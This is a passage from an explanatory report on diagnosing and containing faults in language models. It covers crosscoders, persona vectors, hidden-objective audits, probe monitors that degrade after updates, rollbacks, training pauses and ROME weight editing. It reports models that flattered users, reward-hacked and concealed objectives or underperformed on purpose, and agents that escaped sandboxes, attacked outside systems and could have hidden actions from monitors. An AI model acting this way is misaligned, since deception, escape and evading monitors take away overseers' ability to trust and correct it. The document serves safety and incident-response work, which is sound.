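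Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this reading is often wrong. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. A standard crosscoder reported 3,176 features that existed only in the chat version, but most of these were also in the base version.

The fault lies in how the standard crosscoder keeps few features active. It adds a penalty to the training loss,

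$$\lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{old}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{new}}\rVert\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's importance. Suppose that a concept has strength 1 in the old version and 3 in the new one, and that $f_j = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$. For the old version, training chooses the length $d$ that minimises $(1-d)^2 + 2d = 1 + d^2$, which is $d = 0$. For the new version it minimises $(3-d)^2 + 2d$, which gives $d = 2$. The crosscoder therefore reports a new feature, although the old version had the concept at a third of the strength. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

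They also describe latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two features. A shared feature with length 2 in the old model and length 3 in the new one adds $2 + 3 = 5$ to the penalty. An old-only feature of length 2 and a new-only feature of length 3 that are always active together also add 5, so the penalty does not push training toward the shared feature. In the Gemma crosscoder, some chat-only features had a base-only counterpart pointing in exactly the same direction.

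To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues calculate how well a supposedly new feature explains the old version's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{old}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{new}} - h^{\text{old}}(x_i)\rVert^2.$$

They do the same for the new version and divide the old value by the new one to get $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{old}} / \beta_j^{\text{new}}$. This ratio is near 0 for a truly new feature and near 1 for a feature equally present in both versions. In the shrinkage example, it is 1/3.

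Their correction, BatchTopK, removes the penalty and keeps only the most active features in each batch of text, up to a fixed number. Without the penalty, training no longer pushes a useful direction's length to zero, and a pair of twins takes two of the limited places where one would do. Most of the features that this crosscoder classified as new passed the ratio test. They included features for questions about the model's own feelings, for false statements by the user and for several reasons to refuse. About 40% of them were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

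Minder and colleagues then tested whether the features accounted for the difference between the two versions' predictions. They added the chat directions of a group of features to the base version's activations and ran the result through the chat version's remaining layers. Of the 3,176 features with the highest $\Delta_j$ in the corrected crosscoder, adding the top half removed 50% of the difference over nine tokens near the start of a reply, while adding the bottom half removed only 6%. In the standard crosscoder, features with a high $\Delta_j$ removed no more of the difference than the others.

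A crosscoder misses much of the difference between the versions. Over complete replies, the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of that difference as its features did. It also can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that the model now uses in different situations. This matters for tracing faults because OpenAI's toxic persona was an old feature that fine-tuning had made more active.

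Researchers have since adapted the method to other comparisons. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies it to three checkpoints from one pretraining run and measures how much each feature contributes to correct answers at each checkpoint. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves a set of features for each model so that unrelated models can be compared. Comparing Qwen with Llama, it found a Qwen-only feature that controlled censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. This version might be useful to a deployer that changes supplier, if the deployer can get both models' weights.

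### Checking training data against a persona vector

A developer who already has a trait in mind doesn't need an SAE. *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to find a direction from a description of the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) explains the steps. One set of prompts asks the model to show the trait and another asks it to do the opposite. A judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers discard answers that are incoherent or don't do what the prompt asked. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the remaining answers in each set.

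According to *Concept Influence*, Chen and colleagues showed that these vectors can identify fine-tuning data that will give a model the trait. A developer could then remove those examples before training, when doing so takes almost no effort. To find them, the developer could run each example through the current model and compare how far the activations lie along the vector for the example and for the model's own answer to the same prompt. The airline's supplier could have built a vector for "tells people what they want to hear" and used it to check the highly rated answers before rewarding them.

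Such a check uses activations rather than particular words, so it could in principle flag examples that look harmless to a reader. But it covers only the traits that someone thought to describe. It may also flag harmless material, such as a story with a convincing villain, so developers should inspect high-scoring examples before concluding that they are bad.

### Blind audits

Researchers looking for a fault they planted may be helped by knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues removed this advantage in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit its reward signals and conceal that objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in *AuditBench* (2026). This shows that people can find a concealed objective with the right tools, but four teams and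 one model are too few to rank the tools. In a separate experiment by Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could only converse with the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

A human team can't repeat an audit once it knows the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead. They gave Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods, which made 56 models in all. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

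With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. With this tool, a helper model wrote varied text openings, and the target model continued them outside the usual conversation format. Tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training. SAEs gave little benefit overall.

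The agent sometimes failed to use clues from the SAEs. On a model that cheated at programming tasks by writing answers that fitted only the tests, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The SAE was more useful on a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, where it raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, although two text-only tools reached 15 in 16.

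A more capable investigator might make better use of the same clues. The agent also had only the faulty model, whereas a responder usually has an earlier version to compare it with. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study by Minder and colleagues in which an agent that compared activations from before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the training more accurately than agents that could only send prompts. Both studies used narrow fine-tuning, which probably leaves clearer traces than full post-training.

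### Whether a feature stays the same

A responder who has found a feature will want to recognise it in the next version of the model, but some apparent differences between versions come from the SAEs. Every SAE starts from random weights, and *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that two SAEs can learn considerably different features even if only their starting weights differ. In one test on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, only 30% of the features appeared in both.

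Gerasimov and colleagues measured the problem with 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted two features as the same if the cosine similarity between their directions was at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another SAE. A responder who trained a separate SAE for each version would therefore find no match for roughly 4,100 features, even if the versions were identical. Using one SAE for both versions, as OpenAI did, or a crosscoder avoids this false alarm.

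Removing the unstable features made the model's predictions only slightly worse, while removing far fewer stable ones worsened them much more. The unstable features also lie in a region of the space that is similar from one SAE to the next. The SAEs seem to describe this region with different axes, much as one map might use north and east while another uses north-east and south-east. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) supports this explanation. It tests how well attribution graphs, which record how much features contribute to one another and to the output, carry over between runs with different random seeds. Matching features one to one reproduced 22% of a graph, by the paper's measure, but representing each feature as a combination of several others reproduced 57%.

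The type of SAE also affects how many features are stable. With the kind of penalty that caused problems in crosscoders, 81% of features were stable, compared with 52% with BatchTopK, but the SAE reconstructed the activations less accurately.

The model also changes as training continues. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B's pretraining and found vectors for some traits after just 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but this is still far from chance, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine close to 0. Early vectors could steer the chat model even after all its post-training, although later ones tended to work better. Results for Apertus-8B were broadly similar, except that most of its vectors for "evil" had almost no effect on the chat version.

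A direction can also survive fine-tuning but lose its effect. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers built a steering direction permanently into the weights of five models, then fine-tuned the models on other data. The edit persisted even in runs where the behaviour returned to what it was before the edit. So finding an old component in a new version of a model doesn't show that it still produces the same behaviour, just as locating a fact in a network doesn't guarantee that this is the best place to edit it.

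### Monitors that read a fixed direction

A rough direction may be good enough for steering, because an engineer can increase the strength until it works. Monitoring requires a more accurate direction. If training rotates a feature's direction by 60 degrees, the monitor's reading for the same amount of the feature falls by half, since $\cos 60° = 0.5$, and an alarm with a fixed threshold may not go off.

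Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested how often this happens. He trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B to recognise harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones that resemble them. He then updated the models without changing the probes. He measured the probes' performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

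| Update to the model | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 1.9% of cases | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with an adapter | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| The same adapter, merged into the weights | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuning with an adapter on a quantised model | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Unlike fine-tuning, quantisation is meant to preserve the model's output, which seems to preserve most of the activations too. The probes for personal information were the most fragile, with a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for the probes that distinguished dangerous requests from harmless lookalikes. A small fall in AUC can also matter in practice. The median AUC of the probes for harmful requests fell by only 0.024, but at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the share of harmful requests they caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

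In most cases the model still represented the property, but in a different direction. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. He also found a repair that needs no new labels. The engineer runs the same prompts through the old and new versions, fits a matrix $A$ such that $A\,h^{\text{new}}(x)$ is close to $h^{\text{old}}(x)$, and applies the old probe to the converted activations. Of the 216 cases he tested, 111 needed a repair, and the method worked in all 111 by a lenient standard, which required recovering only half of the lost performance. The probes for personal information and harmful requests recovered almost all of it.

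The repair works only if the developer can still run the old version, which is another reason to keep retired versions in working order. Duan's percentages may not apply to larger models or to a full round of post-training, because he tested two fairly small models and trained only adapters. The cases also overlap heavily, because each combination of model, monitor and update includes six layers and five similar probes.

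Some probes keep working much longer than others as a model trains. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. One type, trained on an early OLMo-3 checkpoint, still had an AUC of about 0.75 on the final one. Another type fell from 0.67 to 0.56, not much better than guessing.

The risk is greater when a developer uses the probe's score as a training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that the score of an unchanged probe can fall while the bad behaviour continues. Its remedy is to keep retraining the probe on the current model's activations during fine-tuning. After any update to the weights, a developer can check a monitor in minutes by running it on a few hundred labelled prompts. Duan could predict fairly well which monitors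 would deteriorate most from information available before an update, such as the type of monitor, its layer and the kind of update, so a developer with many monitors can check those first.

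## Stopping the harm quickly with prompts, filters, rollback and paused training

Tracing a fault to a reward signal or to a direction inside the network can take weeks, and users keep running into the fault in the meantime. Developers and deployers therefore usually contain a failure before they can explain it. The table lists the main ways to contain a failure, roughly from fastest to slowest. The times are estimates for a team that has already prepared the measure.

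| Measure | Who can take it | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt change | The developer in its own apps, a deployer in its own product | Minutes to hours |
| Input or output filter | Either, for the requests it handles | Minutes for a new threshold, hours or days for a retrained filter |
| Withdrawal of a feature or tool | Whoever operates it | Minutes to hours |
| Routing to another model | Either, if a second model is ready | Minutes to hours |
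| Rollback of a model version | The developer, or a deployer that can still get the old version | Hours to days |
| Pause of a training run | The developer | Minutes to hours to stop, often weeks to resume |

### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, saved memories and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably amplified the flattery, and that its main reward signal had become too weak to hold it back. It had also seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*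 goes further than OpenAI and treats the effect of memory as established.

Before launch, the new version did well on OpenAI's test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured flattery, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some of the experts who chat at length with each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style than about flattery, which nobody explicitly named. OpenAI had to choose between the experts' impression and the good test results and user feedback, and it launched the update.

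The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward signal had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings. A model that earns them through flattery will do well in both training and the trial. OpenAI later said it should have paid closer attention to the experts' doubts, which did not depend on ratings.

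The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. It watched feedback and internal signals for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours.

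- The time to detection was about three days, from the first users on 24 April to the Sunday.
- The time to containment was less than a day for the prompt change and about two days for the completed rollback.
- The time to correction is unknown, but it was more than five days. The rollback only restored the old weights, and on 2 May OpenAI was still working on longer-term improvements.

OpenAI says the prompt change mitigated much of the harm, but it published no success rate, so outsiders can't tell how much flattery remained on the Monday, while the rollback was still under way.

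In its first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it planned to give users' long-term satisfaction much more weight when it collects and uses feedback, which is the closest thing to a correction in the notice. OpenAI also added checks for flattery to its launch tests. It promised to block launches over behaviour problems, even when it can't measure them exactly and the user trial looks good.

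### Changing the system prompt

A team can change a system prompt by editing, testing and publishing the text, and new conversations then start with the new instructions. When a developer patches the system prompt in its own app, the patch doesn't reach deployers who use the model through the API. Each deployer has to write a separate patch, and some may not know about the fault.

The tendency also stays in the weights. The patch works only as far as the model follows the instruction, and only on inputs the author thought of. OpenAI's instruction against goblins in Codex also had to list five other creatures. A fault that can't be identified by a single word, such as flattery, is harder still to patch. An instruction to be less agreeable could easily make the model contradict users who are right.

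Side effects like this are easy to miss in a hurried test. If a patch spoils a share $p$ of the answers to unrelated questions, the chance of seeing no spoiled answer in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A clean result on 300 questions therefore rules out only side-effect rates above about 1%. A product that gives a million answers a day could still get 10,000 of them wrong. That may well be acceptable for a day if the original fault is worse, but the team should keep testing after the patch is live.

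The team also has to remove a prompt patch when it replaces the model the patch was written for. An instruction added to curb one model's flattery may make its replacement curt if the new model doesn't flatter users, so a team that rolls back the weights should also restore the prompt that was used with them.

### Filters that adapt to new failures

The fastest way to adjust a filter is to lower its blocking threshold, which takes minutes but also blocks more harmless requests. A new kind of failure needs a new or retrained filter, which is difficult to build because responders have very few examples of the failure at first.

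In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how to defend quickly against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. A language model wrote many variations on each observed jailbreak, and these became training data for the defence. The best of the five methods they compared retrained an input filter. After seeing one example of each type of jailbreak, the filter cut the success rate of further attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240. For attacks that differed more from the examples, the factor was more than 15. Models and attacks have changed a great deal since 2024, so the exact factors matter less now than the finding that a filter can learn from one example. These results don't include the time needed to find that example.

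The main drawback of a stricter filter is false refusals. When a fault is rare, even a fairly accurate filter can block more good answers than bad ones. Suppose one in 1,000 of the airline assistant's answers contains a false promise, and a new output filter catches 95% of these but also blocks 0.5% of good answers. Out of 100,000 answers, it blocks 95 bad ones and about 500 good ones, so about 84% of the answers it blocks are good.

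One remedy is to add a slower, more careful second check. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a system for monitoring agents during training and evaluation. Small classifiers read the model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the agent's actions and reasoning over the whole session. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

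OpenAI uses similar monitors for customers of Astra, a model with advanced hacking abilities. *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that these monitors would sometimes stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be able to review a paused action, but a task sent through the API just stops. OpenAI expected more of these interruptions at launch than it ultimately wants, but it did not give a false-alarm rate, which a deployer would need. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, in case an update that catches a new attack lets an old one back in.

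Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that the company built after Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. When an agent tries to escape its test environment, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also built a second version for training, which it modified to avoid rewarding the model for evading the classifier.

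When a filter only raises an alarm, the activity continues until someone responds. In August 2026 OpenAI published a rule that, for its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past the company's network restrictions and sent 18 requests for help to an outside chatbot. The automatic stop did not work, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. If this alert was of the most serious kind, staff missed the 30-minute target by two hours.

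### Withdrawing a feature or switching models

An operator can turn off a feature or tool in minutes if they have built a switch for it. Everyone then loses the feature, including the people for whom it worked. But the effect is predictable, because an assistant without access to the refund system can't issue a refund. It can still promise one, so turning off a tool stops harmful actions more reliably than harmful words.

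OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that the usual pre-deployment tests had missed. The company then used those failures to write new tests.

When a tool is missing, agents sometimes look for another way to finish the task. Anthropic has observed this when the target of a test is offline or the task is impossible. The September incident at OpenAI began similarly. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the agent's search tool had returned irrelevant results, so the agent wrote code to query other search engines directly. An operator who withdraws a tool should therefore also block the obvious substitutes and tell the agent to stop and report when it can't continue.

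Routing sends some or all requests to a different model while the faulty one stays in place. A deployer can do this without the developer's help if it has already tested a second model with its own prompts and tools. An untested model may have new faults that the deployer doesn't know about. The second model also needs enough servers for the extra requests. If it normally handles 10% of requests, it needs ten times its usual capacity to handle all of them.

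Routing can be narrower than a rollback. The airline might send only refund questions to the February model version, which gave 4 false promises in 200 questions, and keep the March version, with 171, for everything else. If a classifier recognises 90% of refund questions, the expected number of false promises is

$$0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 171 \approx 21$$

in 200. Most of these come from the questions that the classifier misses, so a better classifier would help more than a better backup model. Routing also fails when both models have the same fault, which is quite likely if they learned from the same ratings or if one learned from the other's answers.

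### Rolling back a model version

A rollback removes the new version's behaviour more completely than a prompt can, because the old weights predate the training that produced it. The developer has to find the old checkpoint and its prompt and settings, load it onto servers, and move users across in stages while watching for errors. OpenAI said the GPT-4o rollback took a day because it had to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. If OpenAI moved users at a steady rate, the faulty version still answered half of that day's requests.

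A developer can also roll back a model that is still in training. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking (earning rewards without doing the task) while training its Mythos Preview model with reinforcement learning. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, changed the training tasks so that the model would not learn it again, and resumed training. It lost three days of training as a result.

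The change to the tasks made this a correction, whereas the GPT-4o rollback only contained the fault. Early detection also reduced the amount of work lost. Anthropic did not notice the reward hacking in an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in training, when returning to a clean checkpoint would have discarded much more work.

### When going back is harmful or impossible

A rollback brings back the old version's faults, and some of them may be the reason for the new one. If a fault appeared in Astra, for example, OpenAI could move its users back to GPT-5.6 Sol. But in OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks aimed at hacking, Sol refused 59% of the requests, compared with 91.5% for Astra. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking exercises and left the surrounding security systems open to attack as a shortcut. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to get into those systems in 56% of tests,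 while Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own figures, published shortly before it released Astra. Even so, a rollback to Sol would need stricter filters, and a mild fault in Astra would hardly justify it.

Rolling back a model can break software that depends on the new version. Deployers rewrite prompts for the new version, and their code may rely on its tool-calling format or its longer input limit. Conversations and saved notes that it wrote also stay in the system after the rollback. In a product that looks up documents, going back to an old embedding model requires rebuilding the index to match. A deployer can limit these problems by continuing to run its tests on the previous version until the new one has proved reliable.

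Some users will prefer the faulty version. The people who tried the flattering GPT-4o, for example, seemed to like it. A developer can rightly overrule users when the behaviour harms them or others, but it should expect complaints and can't use satisfaction ratings to judge whether the rollback worked.

A developer can't roll back an open-source model after publishing its weights, as Roetzer says in an article from the Marketing AI Institute. The developer can publish a corrected version and ask hosting sites to remove the old one, but existing copies keep working. However, a company that runs open weights on its own servers can return to an old version whenever it likes, even if the developer has stopped supporting it.

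### Pausing training in 2026

Pausing training prevents a model from learning more from a bad reward or task, and it stops agents from doing damage during training. Stopping agents became urgent in 2026 because some had reached the internet from environments meant to contain them. A pause does not protect people who are already using a faulty model. If the airline's supplier had stopped all training on 9 March, its released model would have kept promising refunds.

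| Began | Company | What stopped | What has resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release; research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | Reinforcement learning after two weeks; the largest planned run, also on hold, on 28 August; other work case by case |
| July or August | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments; security tests of unreleased models | The tests and most reinforcement learning by 31 August |
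| September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Nothing before January 2027 |

A reinforcement learning environment is a practice setting, such as a simulated computer with a task and a way to score the result. Developers train a single model on many of these, so Anthropic could stop the riskier ones for several weeks and continue with the rest. It told Axios that it wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated computers on which agents work (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). On 31 August, some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review, and others for a better version of the classifier.

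OpenAI stopped whole classes of work after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. It soon restored a limited way of running code, then decided for each kind of work whether it could safely resume. In mid-August a significant share of the work on Astra was still on hold. The pause had also stopped safety research, so OpenAI moved that to the new, better protected systems first. OpenAI says the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 1 September it was still holding back some small experimental runs.

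The difference in scope makes sense given the causes. Anthropic's models had reached the internet because an outside evaluator had left a connection open. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a sealed sandbox through an unknown flaw that might also have affected any other run on similar systems.

A selective pause depends on knowing which environments are dangerous, and Anthropic's experience suggests this can be difficult. In April 2026 it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could cheat. It also found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. A full freeze also helps anyone tracing a fault, because the list of possible causes stops growing.

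Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating, to see what effect they would have. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. The comparison models, which included the same model before this training, all misbehaved less. Training on 80 flawed environments with nothing to counteract them is far worse than an ordinary training run, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage a few would do. But it supports pausing suspect environments rather than only adding monitors around them.

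Even after OpenAI's July pause and weeks of work on network restrictions, the agent that contacted the chatbot got out on 20 September through a flaw in the filtering of internet addresses. According to IANS, the reward signal had correctly penalised this behaviour, and OpenAI will not resume training the model involved.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that training resumed 11 days after the pause began. That count starts on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the one affected run. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the decision to halt development to 25 September, which would make the wider pause about six days long. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out, and it fixed the flaws they used to reach the live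 internet. OpenAI makes the fairly modest claim that these teams found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

Anthropic, by contrast, paused in November because it wanted better protection for its weights and better alignment before it began training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that no incident had prompted the pause. It will last at least six weeks, and *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (UNN, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend it if the company is not satisfied by January.

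Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Amodei presents this as a way to slow down AI that improves itself, but it could also keep some faults from passing to the next model. The wait would have been long enough to catch GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI recognised in three days, but not the goblins, which took months.

Outsiders can check little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see the new one. It still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned it in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. OpenAI did let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to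 hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but as of 22 October they had not verified the repairs.

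## Correcting the weights by editing, unlearning or retraining

OpenAI's rollback withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o but did not repair its weights. A developer can repair a model by editing certain weights directly, training it to unlearn certain material, or repeating part of post-training with different examples or rewards.

Editing performs poorly in realistic tests, even though it looks ideal for responding to an incident because it needs no training run and changes one thing at a time. The corrections that OpenAI and Anthropic have described in detail were all changes to post-training.

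### A layer as a store of keys and values

Every layer of a language model contains a small two-step network. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treated the weight matrix of the second step, $W$, as a store of facts. When the model reads the last token of a name such as "Pierre Curie", the first step produces a list of numbers $k$, the key, which identifies him. The second step multiplies the key by $W$ to produce another list, the value $v = Wk$, which carries facts about him, such as his work in physics, to the later layers.

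ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes $W$ so that one key retrieves a different value. For example, an engineer might use it to make the model place Curie's work in medicine.

1. The engineer runs his name through the model after 50 short random openings and averages the keys, which gives $k_*$.
2. A search finds a value $v_*$ that makes "medicine" the likely answer when it replaces the layer's normal output. The search penalises changes to the way the model continues "Pierre Curie is a", to preserve the rest of what it has learned about him.
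3. The engineer replaces $W$ with a matrix $\hat W$ that turns $k_*$ into $v_*$ and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys already in use and the columns of $V$ their values. The new matrix should minimise $\lVert \hat W K - V \rVert^2$ subject to $\hat W k_* = v_*$. If $W$ was the best fit before the edit, setting the derivative of this constrained problem to zero gives

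$$(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top, \qquad C = KK^\top,$$

where $\Lambda$ is a column of unknown numbers. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$, and choosing $\Lambda$ so that the constraint holds, gives the ROME update:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

- $v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap between the value the engineer wants and the value the key retrieves now.
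- $C$ records which directions the existing keys use most. Meng and colleagues estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia. Multiplying by its inverse turns the update away from busy directions.
- The denominator scales the update so that $k_*$ retrieves exactly $v_*$.

The update is a rank-one matrix, which is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, $W$ has about 67 million entries, but 20,480 numbers describe the whole edit. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how this regular structure can help identify the edited layer, which would be useful to a responder who suspects an unrecorded edit.

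For a toy example, let keys and values have two numbers each and let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that every key retrieves itself. The keys in use are four copies of $(1, 0)$ and one of $(0, 1)$, so $C$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. The engineer wants the key $(1, 1)$ to retrieve $(1, 3)$. The gap is $(0, 2)$, $C^{-1}k_*$ is $(0.25, 1)$, and the denominator is 1.25. Therefore $\Lambda = (0, 1.6)$ and

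$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1.6 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 2.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix turns $(1, 1)$ into $(1, 3)$. The common key $(1, 0)$ now retrieves $(1, 0.4)$, an error of 0.4, and the rare key $(0, 1)$ retrieves $(0, 2.6)$, an error of 1.6. Without $C$, the same edit would shift both by 1. The squared errors over all five keys add up to 3.2 with $C$ and 5 without it, so the formula reduces the damage, but even the best edit has some side effects when the new key overlaps with old ones.

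### Good scores on the original tests

Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false statements, which a model is unlikely to have learned already. An edit succeeded if the new answer became more probable than the old one. They also tried reworded prompts and measured side effects on similar subjects for which the old answer was still right. These are the percentages for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights.

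| Method | Success | Success on paraphrases | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Unrestricted fine-tuning spread the new answer to the wrong subjects, while limited fine-tuning failed on many paraphrases. ROME largely avoided both problems. After the edit about Curie, the model credited him with inventing the first vaccine, but its description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, didn't change. Fifteen volunteers judged that ROME's text fitted the new fact better than text from limited fine-tuning but was somewhat less fluent.

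ROME edits one fact at a time, and in one direction only. A model that has learned a new answer to "Where does this person work?" may still give the old answer to "Who works there?". Later methods handle more facts. MEMIT, from the same group, spreads thousands of edits over several layers. AlphaEdit restricts each weight change to directions that barely affect existing knowledge. The older MEND trains a second network to convert a corrected answer into a weight change. GRACE and WISE leave the original weights alone and add a separate memory.

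The researchers designed these methods mainly for statements with a subject and an answer, such as an outdated fare rule. But the airline assistant's real fault was a tendency to promise refunds in many kinds of conversations, which an engineer can't write as one key and one value.

### Worse scores in realistic tests

In a more realistic test, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, took questions that a model had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers one at a time, and asked again. On Llama 2 7B, six editing methods succeeded in 38.5% of cases on average, compared with about 96% under the usual test conditions. A form of fine-tuning did best, at 61.1%, while ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

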